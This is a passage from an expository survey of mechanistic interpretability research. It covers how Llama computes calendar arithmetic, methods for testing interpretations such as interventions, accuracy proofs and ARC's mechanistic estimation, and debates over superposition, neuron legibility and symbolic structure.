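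The researchers also used the waves to change answers. For example, four months after March is July, the seventh month, so setting the waves to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer to June. On average, these changes worked in all four tasks, but only when the researchers made the waves ten times as strong as usual. For some questions, such as "three months after January", the method mostly failed.

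Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of the adding. The months and weekdays tasks rely on subsets of the same neurons. For steps of up to one cycle, and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
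| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and pushes the state in a direction on the circle with the same period. When the model adds four hours to 18:00, the pushes of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles.

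Llama's neurons can also multiply, unlike ReLU neurons. Each computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. This helps explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, but it doesn't show that the neurons follow the clock formula exactly. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs.

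Individually, some of these neurons seem to follow rough rules. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. Switching off only these two neurons shifted probability from even answers to neighbouring odd ones, or the reverse. A list of rules and a set of circles can therefore describe the same neurons, but the circles also explain how the neurons' outputs combine.

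Weekdays fit less neatly than months, since the copying tests worked only if Monday counted as 5, not 1, while the tests that set the waves worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues can't explain the numbering, and they chose it for the copying tests after seeing the results, so those tests are weaker evidence for weekdays than for months. Switching off the 28 neurons, a test that doesn't depend on any numbering, cut weekday accuracy by more than half.

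### From a shape to an algorithm

Moving a month to another point on its circle would change the model's answer whether the model adds on the circle or in base 10, because both methods have to start from the right month. A test on the input alone therefore can't show which method the model uses, so it can't resolve the apparent contradiction between the base-10 result and the earlier finding that models use the circles of weekdays and months for addition.

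A reader can learn from a shape what a network represents, but not which algorithm the network runs on that representation. An interpreter who finds a circle of twelve months should look at the layer and token where the inputs are combined and check which periods appear there. It also helps to find cases where the competing algorithms lead to different predictions, such as sums of 9 and 21 for months.

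Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require counting forwards, so Mistral 7B may work differently. They also did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. The circle for the answer forms in the layers after the addition, so it may help with this conversion or only record the result.

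## Testing whether a reading is right

Llama-3.1-8B stores the months on a circle but adds them in base 10, so a clear picture of a network's states can suggest the wrong algorithm. Researchers test readings in four main ways. In order of how much a pass tells us, they are:

1. Remove the components that the reading names, and see whether performance falls.
2. Change an internal state, and see whether the output changes as the reading predicts.
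3. Replace the network with an idealised version built from the reading, and see whether the results stay the same.
4. Use the reading to prove how accurate the network is, with less work than trying every input.

### Removing, changing and idealising

If deleting a component makes a network perform much worse, the network depends on that component, but the result doesn't show what the component does. Switching off 28 neurons in Llama made it much worse at calendar questions. The same drop could have happened if those neurons had been rotating a circular representation of the months.

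Changing a state is more informative because the reading has to predict a particular new output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For P, P, Q, R, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". Suppose that a reading says certain directions in the network's states record whether the first pair matches. A researcher can test this in three steps:

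1. Run the network on S, T, U, U, where the first pair doesn't match.
2. Copy the contents of those directions into a run on P, P, Q, R.
3. Check the output. If the reading is right, the network now treats both pairs as non-matching and answers "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted output. The copying tests on months and sums in Llama work the same way.

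A wrong reading can still pass a test, as the coset reading did in networks that add modulo 53. Wu and colleagues therefore regard a pass as weaker evidence than a failure. They add that interventions don't measure how much simpler a reading is than the weights.

An idealised version of a network tests all parts of a reading together. If it is accurate, the proposed algorithm works, but the original network may not use that algorithm. Even networks that almost always failed at modular addition had accurate idealised versions. Comparing the two networks' logits on every input, including those the original gets wrong, is a better test. However, a formula can fit the logits even when the network uses a different method, as the clock formula did for a network that used the pizza method.

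### Proving accuracy from a reading

Wu and colleagues turned their vector-set reading of card-shuffling networks into a program called a verifier. It takes the network's weights and a label giving each neuron's representation and vector set. It returns a percentage that is guaranteed not to exceed the network's true accuracy. A mistaken reading can lower this percentage, but the guarantee holds even if the labels are wrong.

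Two verifiers need no reading at all. One always returns 0%, which is true of any network but useless. The other, called brute force, runs the network on every possible input and returns its exact accuracy. A reading is useful if it leads to a verifier that is faster than brute force and still guarantees more than 0%. The one built by Wu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the reading exactly.
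2. Find its margin for each pair of inputs, which is the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin. This is the distance between the two networks.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2, a margin of 3. In the real network, the right answer's score is 0.8 lower, and no wrong answer's score differs by more than 1.5. The distance is then 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, which is less than the margin. The real network scores the right answer 4.2 and every wrong answer at most 3.5, so it also answers correctly.

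The 120 shuffles of five cards make 14,400 pairs, and brute force computes 120 scores for each. The verifier uses two shortcuts. In the idealised network, an answer's score depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run finds it. An inequality then bounds the distance for each pair without requiring all 120 scores. With m neurons, the work grows like m × 120² instead of m × 120³.

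Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on these shuffles, and all of them were always right. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks had a guarantee close to 100% and most of the others had 0%. For the 55 networks in which the researchers saw no departure from the reading, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

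They also built a verifier from the coset reading, but it couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The reading leaves many weights undetermined, and the verifier has to assume the worst about them. The idealised networks had positive margins, but their distances from the original networks were larger than those margins.

The neurons in these networks were close to constant on cosets, so a guarantee of 0% doesn't show that the coset reading is false. Wu and colleagues note that turning an informal reading into a proof takes judgement, and that a less pessimistic verifier might have done better. A poor guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against a reading, though a good one is strong evidence for it, so proofs and interventions complement each other.

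### A bound on one layer

Yip and colleagues used a proof to check their reading of a single layer, in which each neuron is a rectangle under a curve. Brute force would run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. They limited the error using only the weights:

1. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2. Within a rectangle, the curve therefore can't differ from the rectangle's height by more than twice the distance from the point where the two meet.
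2. Add up the largest possible gaps for all the neurons. The total is the same for every pair of inputs and every answer, so one calculation covers all of them.
3. Add an allowance for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice the input phase.

The time this takes is proportional to the number of parameters, the network's individual weights. No method that reads every weight can do better than that. The limits apply to the part of ReLU that acts as an absolute value, because the rest is linear and easy to describe directly. As a fraction of the integral's average size, the errors were:

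| Frequency | Measured error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any limit below 1 as informative. In other networks where the measured errors were small, the median limit was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a cruder method, so the reading roughly halves the error they can't rule out.

The proved limits in the table are still 11 to 16 times the measured errors. The sum is too large where the rectangles overlap and too small where they leave gaps. Neighbouring overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no fast way to calculate by how much. They treat the looseness of the limits as a sign that they don't fully understand how the network places its rectangles. The limits also cover only the size of the error, so they don't guarantee that the right answer scores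 highest.

### Estimating as well as sampling does

Checking every input is impossible if the inputs can be any real numbers. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, therefore judges readings by comparing them with sampling. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, deduced from the network's structure and not from its results on examples. For the same amount of computation, the estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling. ARC conjectures that such an estimate is always possible, given suitable advice about the network. The estimate doesn't have to come with a guarantee, as a verifier's result does.

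A single ReLU neuron shows how deduction can beat sampling. If its input is a random number from the standard bell curve, calculus shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The group that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the answer is position 4. These are recurrent networks with a few ReLU neurons, and they give every position a score after reading the whole list.

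| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network | ARC's assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully understood |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not fully understood |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built network, one neuron's final value is ReLU(second − first) and the other's is ReLU(first − second). For 3 and 1, these are 0 and 2, so the network outputs position 2.

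The trained network makes about one mistake in 13,000 pairs. Its preference between the two positions has the form a₀ × first − a₁ × second, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular coefficient is the larger of the two. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network is wrong only on a sliver of pairs where the two numbers are almost the same. From the geometry, this sliver makes up about 1 in 2π × 2,048 of all pairs, or 1 in 13,000. Estimating such a rare error equally well by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

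### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much about the network's performance is still a coincidence. A check that could equally have gone either way costs 1 bit. A match to within 1 part in 2,048 costs 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The explanation of the 10-parameter network costs:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
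- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the close match between coefficients in the other two regions

The total is 40 bits. The network's accuracy adds almost nothing to it, since the explanation predicts that accuracy nearly exactly. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. It considers 40 bits of optimisation plausible for this network but doesn't measure the amount separately, so the assessment is partly a matter of judgement.

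Checking every region separately would not count as understanding a deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

### The network with 432 parameters

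ARC worked out the roles of five of the 16 neurons in the network for lists of ten. Because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, a neuron can help compute a maximum. Three of the neurons track the largest number so far while leaving out one recent number, and two of these also subtract the latest number.

One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn and take the maximum of the rest. In the list 0.3, 1.9, 1.2, the maximum is still 1.9 if we leave out 0.3 or 1.2, but it falls to 1.2, the second-largest number, if we leave out 1.9. ARC's hand-built network does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

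However, the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The other 11 neurons mostly have many strong connections, and the errors from approximating them grow as the analysis proceeds. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. ARC said in January 2026 that success would be a major research breakthrough.

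Deduction has already estimated the average output of some untrained networks more accurately than sampling, using the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The method calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the neurons' outputs, how the outputs vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. In some cases, its squared error was less than a hundredth of that from sampling. The post *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies deductive methods to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of logic puzzles.

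Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so these results provide little evidence about trained networks. A program could also meet ARC's standard with a calculation that no person can follow. ARC accepts this, and calls its approach "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

### Several readings can pass the same test

The standard tests often don't single out one reading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute it are "A or B, but not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". The network is small enough to search for every reading of certain kinds.

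In one search, researchers removed parts of a network that computes XOR and checked whether the remaining parts, called a circuit, still computed it. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 in total.

In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions always gave the predicted output. They found 159 such places, including at least one for each algorithm.

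Larger networks had more readings. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers alone.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so few tests can expose a wrong reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings that fit it, at least up to four gates. So the problem may be less severe for tasks as complex as modular addition, but nobody has shown that it disappears.

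Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem with interchange interventions, which need a map that translates the network's states into the proposed algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, so they look for variables in particular directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task passes the test in every network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's state preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough map can then in effect look up the input and set the layer to a state that produces the predicted answer.

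They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only in fully trained models.

Restricting the test to linear maps avoids this result, but could miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. The dilemma doesn't directly undermine the evidence that Llama adds months in base 10, because the tests behind that evidence copied the contents of fixed sets of directions.

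### Replies to the problem of several readings

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But their learned maps did succeed on held-out test examples, so checking a map on new examples is not enough to show that a reading is right.

A better safeguard is to report how complicated a map has to be to work. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers worked that well only later in training. The complexity of the simplest successful map therefore gives some information about what the model has learned. But there is no agreed way to weigh that complexity against accuracy. Earlier researchers who trained small networks to read information from a model's states faced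 the same problem and didn't settle it.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique reading. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Several readings of a network could likewise be acceptable if each lets people predict and control it. Some researchers have defended an intervention method on these grounds, after critics objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works.

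Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for those who want a single reading. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one reading, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They think it is more promising to combine several kinds of test and to require that a reading explain all of a network's states, including those in the parts the reading leaves out.

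Accuracy proofs can help in both respects, because they have to cover the whole network and they favor short readings. A verifier that ran both the network and an eight-layer map on every input would be slower than brute force. Two different readings could still both lead to fast proofs with good guarantees. We could then compare the proofs, but one might be faster while the other guaranteed higher accuracy.

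## Where descriptions that suit people mislead, and where they hold

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, a researcher may choose the one that is easiest to follow. Four assumptions make an explanation easier to follow: each concept the network uses has a word for it, each feature is a single direction, each neuron has one function, and the computation is a list of clean symbolic steps. Each assumption fits some networks well and others poorly, and experiments can often show how well it fits a particular network.

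### A concept has a word

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with the 37th move of a game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move came from a general concept that people still don't understand. They argue that people need new words for such concepts, partly because familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked sentiment fairly well. Given that name, we may assume the network's concept is the same as ours, whereas with an invented word we would remember to check.

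Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary words may always exist, but think it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form the word "houseboat".

They create a new word for a language model in three steps:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding.
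2. Use the token in prompts, and pair each prompt with a response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the fitting responses. The other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

Google's Gemma model never met the limits when asked to "ensure" that its answers were 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words long, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure". When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. Another new word, used to request variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

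Both words taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those that were "extremely not good". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused, which fits its tendency to score refusals low. The discovery is modest because the scores alone would have revealed this tendency.

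Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, provide a better test of whether ordinary words are enough. They trained new words for seven behaviours, such as flattery and short answers, and asked the model what each word meant. They then put the model's own explanation into the prompt in place of the word:

| In the prompt | Average share of the intended change in behaviour |
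|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The best of several synonyms | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

A single existing word usually fails, but a paragraph of existing words works nearly as well as a new word on average. One exception was a new word that made the model produce "like" more often, where the paragraph achieved only 32% of the change.

Some words also affect models in ways people would not expect. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. So a word can pass a test on the model and still mislead a reader.

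People can sometimes learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. In a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, summarised by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, four chess grandmasters solved puzzles, rather than reading explanations, to learn concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding, but it is hard to judge how complete it was. All four had won world titles, so the study provides little evidence about what other people could learn.

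An interpreter can use a word to describe a network if people who know only that word can predict what the network will do with new inputs. The word has failed if they need a growing list of exceptions, or if putting it in the prompt produces little of the expected effect. For arithmetic, mathematics often provides terms that everyday language lacks, such as "a cosine of frequency 14", which is short and exact.

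### A feature is a single direction

A feature is a property of the input that a network's internal state records. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the state for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

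There is good practical evidence for this picture. Researchers made one model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening a single component of its states. A neuron in a transformer also changes the state along a single direction, because it adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that these vectors steer models about as well as directions that researchers obtain by training. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering also shows only that one direction is enough to change the output, and the feature may take up other directions too.

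The circles for weekdays and months are the best-known counterexample. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we measure each month along the direction that points to December. December scores 1, but January and November both score 0.87, and February and October both score 0.5. We need a second direction, at right angles to the first, to tell the months in each pair apart.

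Engels and colleagues, who found the circles, count a feature as multi-dimensional only if we can't split it into smaller features that are independent or that never occur together. Needing two directions isn't enough, since two separate features would also need two. The two coordinates of a circle aren't independent. For example, if a month scores 1 on the December direction, it must score 0 on the other.

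By this definition, weekdays are a less clear case than they first seemed. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's states cluster at the seven days, so seven directions, with only one active at a time, might describe the states equally well, though they would leave out the order of the days.

Numbers and character counts are stronger counterexamples because the shape of their representations affects what the model can compute. GPT-J's states for numbers lie close to a straight line, but adding by moving along that line usually gives wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise relies on curves that it can rotate to compare character counts with line widths.

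A single direction is a reasonable description of a property that is either present or absent, or that varies from weak to strong, if moving the state along the direction changes the output as predicted. One sign that the description fails is that inputs the network treats differently have the same value along the direction. Another is that the direction predicts the property well, but changing the state along it has little effect on the output. A high R-squared doesn't rule out either problem.

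### A neuron has one job

In early work on image networks, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping patterns. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

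The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. Suppose one feature raises the activity of two neurons, and another feature raises the activity of the first neuron and lowers that of the second. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there are only two features for two neurons, and the features' activity patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so there is no superposition.

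Many interpretability researchers responded by studying features instead of individual neurons. They trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each state as a much longer list of these features, with only a few active at a time.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had mostly been unnecessary. Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence for superposition, which included a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later layer reads that combination. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both share.

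Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds. The result for smaller networks matters most, because under superposition a network short of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

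Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent extra jobs had developed from the first. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

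*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements of a newer Qwen model. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons.

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **Descriptions predict activity.** Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.
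- **Descriptions can partly replace neurons.** Switching off a neuron does some damage to the model's predictions. Simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

Comparison with random text is an easy test, since even a vague description such as "something about geography" would often pass. In the harder repair test, about a quarter of the damage remains unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

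Researchers outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

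Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects more superposition in the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its results, because the need for compression is greater there. Among the neurons, interference between overlapping features would create too much noise. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* weakens one apparent example of superposition. A small network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but its advantage disappeared when researchers removed the task's unintended mixing of inputs.

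Critics of the Goodfire work object mainly to how much people conclude from it. In Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda says the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. ARC's attempts to explain a network of 432 parameters show how hard it can be to explain a whole network, even when a few of its neurons are legible.

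The most detailed criticism, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models. For each, it measured how many neurons must stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original figure for Goodfire's model, which was 7.8% of its active neurons, left out a group of neurons that is always on. The post recalculated the figure with that group included and got about 18%. If the strongest neurons are chosen from all the groups together, 12% is enough.

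These counts don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they show that even if the claim is true, someone would still have to combine hundreds of thousands of descriptions to explain a single token.

The choice of inputs is another difficulty, because a description based on ordinary text may not hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research was originally meant, in part, to anticipate problems in such situations.

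Describing every neuron in a network may not be enough to explain its algorithm. In He and colleagues' networks for clock arithmetic, a single frequency describes each neuron well, but someone with a perfect list of these descriptions would still have to work out how the neurons' errors cancel.

A neuron can also seem to have several functions because the observer lacks the right mathematical tool. A neuron that fires for 4, 9, 14 and 19 looks arbitrary until someone notices that each number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

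Researchers can therefore start with single neurons, especially their strong activations, and check each description on near misses as well as on random text. The framing has failed if weak activations matter, if the description becomes a list of unrelated cases, or if the neurons' separate descriptions don't predict what they do together.

### A computation is a list of clean symbolic steps

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts, so adding up one vector per concept gives both sentences the same state. A person would avoid this by giving each symbol a position, with "cats" as the subject, "chase" as the verb and "dogs" as the object. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks store information in a similar way. They call the symbols *fillers* and their positions *roles*.

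Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). To encode CA, we multiply each letter's value by its role and add the results: 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). AC becomes (1, 3), so the order is preserved. In the general formula, fillers are vectors too:

state = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, a table of each entry of the filler f multiplied by each entry of the role r. The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may not be visible in the numbers.

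The method, which McCoy and colleagues call DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Guess which fillers and roles the task needs.
2. Train the vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's internal states.
3. Put the formula's output in place of those states.
4. Check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

They first tried it on ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula worked on at least 99.98% of test lists in every network. Counting from the left alone worked poorly. Identifying each letter by its neighbours did worse than counting from both ends, even though it allowed 729 possible roles instead of 21, so the method doesn't succeed just because it has more numbers to adjust. Ignoring position also failed on these networks, but it worked on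 other networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models and found that the state at a full stop holds much of the preceding sentence. For sentences with varied grammar, positions counted from both ends of the sentence described these states better than grammatical roles did. So the states had symbolic structure, but not the sentence tree a linguist would draw.

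Grammatical roles did better when GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had to transform sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's states for the input across all layers in six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. Roles designed for each task worked best in all six, and accuracy was never more than 2.36 percentage points below the model's own.

They also edited parts of the structure. In −2 + 3 × (−4), for example, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98%. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

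A network might store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated concepts instead of combining roles and fillers. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when fitting the formula. If the network stored pairs separately, the formula could place the omitted ones only by chance, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance in nearly all the letter networks and on the language models' full stops. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the same role-filler hypothesis and uses it to explain a range of interpretability methods.

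Researchers using this method have to guess the roles, and a role scheme with more detail than the network uses can still pass. More importantly here, McCoy and colleagues describe how the states are organised, not how the network produces them. Their formula shows that GPT-OSS keeps track of which number is multiplied, but not how it multiplies. Symbolic structure in a state is therefore only indirect evidence that the network computes in symbolic steps.

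Llama's calendar arithmetic provides more direct evidence, because researchers could copy the intermediate total from a month question into an ordinary sum. At this level, it is accurate to describe the calculation as two steps, adding and then converting the total to a month. Within the first step, however, neurons combine waves with several periods at once, and researchers have found nothing there that corresponds to adding digits and carrying.

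A model's own list of steps can be wrong as well, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding by the school method.

Researchers can describe a computation as a list of steps if they can find each intermediate result, copy it into the model's run on another input and get the output that the remaining steps would produce. If no such result exists at any layer, the steps are probably only a person's way of solving the task. A model's mistakes can also help show whether it follows the steps. GPT-J's mistakes in addition, for example, didn't follow the pattern that forgotten carries would produce.

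## Whether the stock of mathematical tools must keep growing

Researchers needed the Fourier transform to understand how Llama adds months, and group theory to understand how networks combine card shuffles. One view is that a few such tools are enough, because a task's symmetry fixes the form of any solution a network can learn. The other is that each new kind of task requires its own mathematics, so interpreters will always have more to learn.

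### Waves that follow from symmetry

A network is invariant to a group if applying any element of the group to the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, a network that recognises a shape at any angle is invariant to rotations. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, the weights of an invariant network must consist of the group's irreducible representations, up to a fixed linear transformation. For rotations of a circle, these representations are the ordinary waves.

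The simplest case is a neuron with four inputs arranged in a circle. It multiplies each input by a complex weight, adds the results and outputs the squared size of the total. The argument then has five steps:

1. Invariance means that moving every input one place around the circle doesn't change the output.
2. Moving the inputs one way has the same effect as moving the weights the other way. The neuron must therefore compute the same function with the moved weights as with the original ones.
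3. Two lists of weights give the same squared size for every input only if one list is the other multiplied by a complex number u of size 1.
4. Each weight is therefore u times the one before it. If the first weight is 1, the list is 1, u, u², u³.
5. Four moves bring the weights back to where they started, so u⁴ = 1. The only solutions are 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1.

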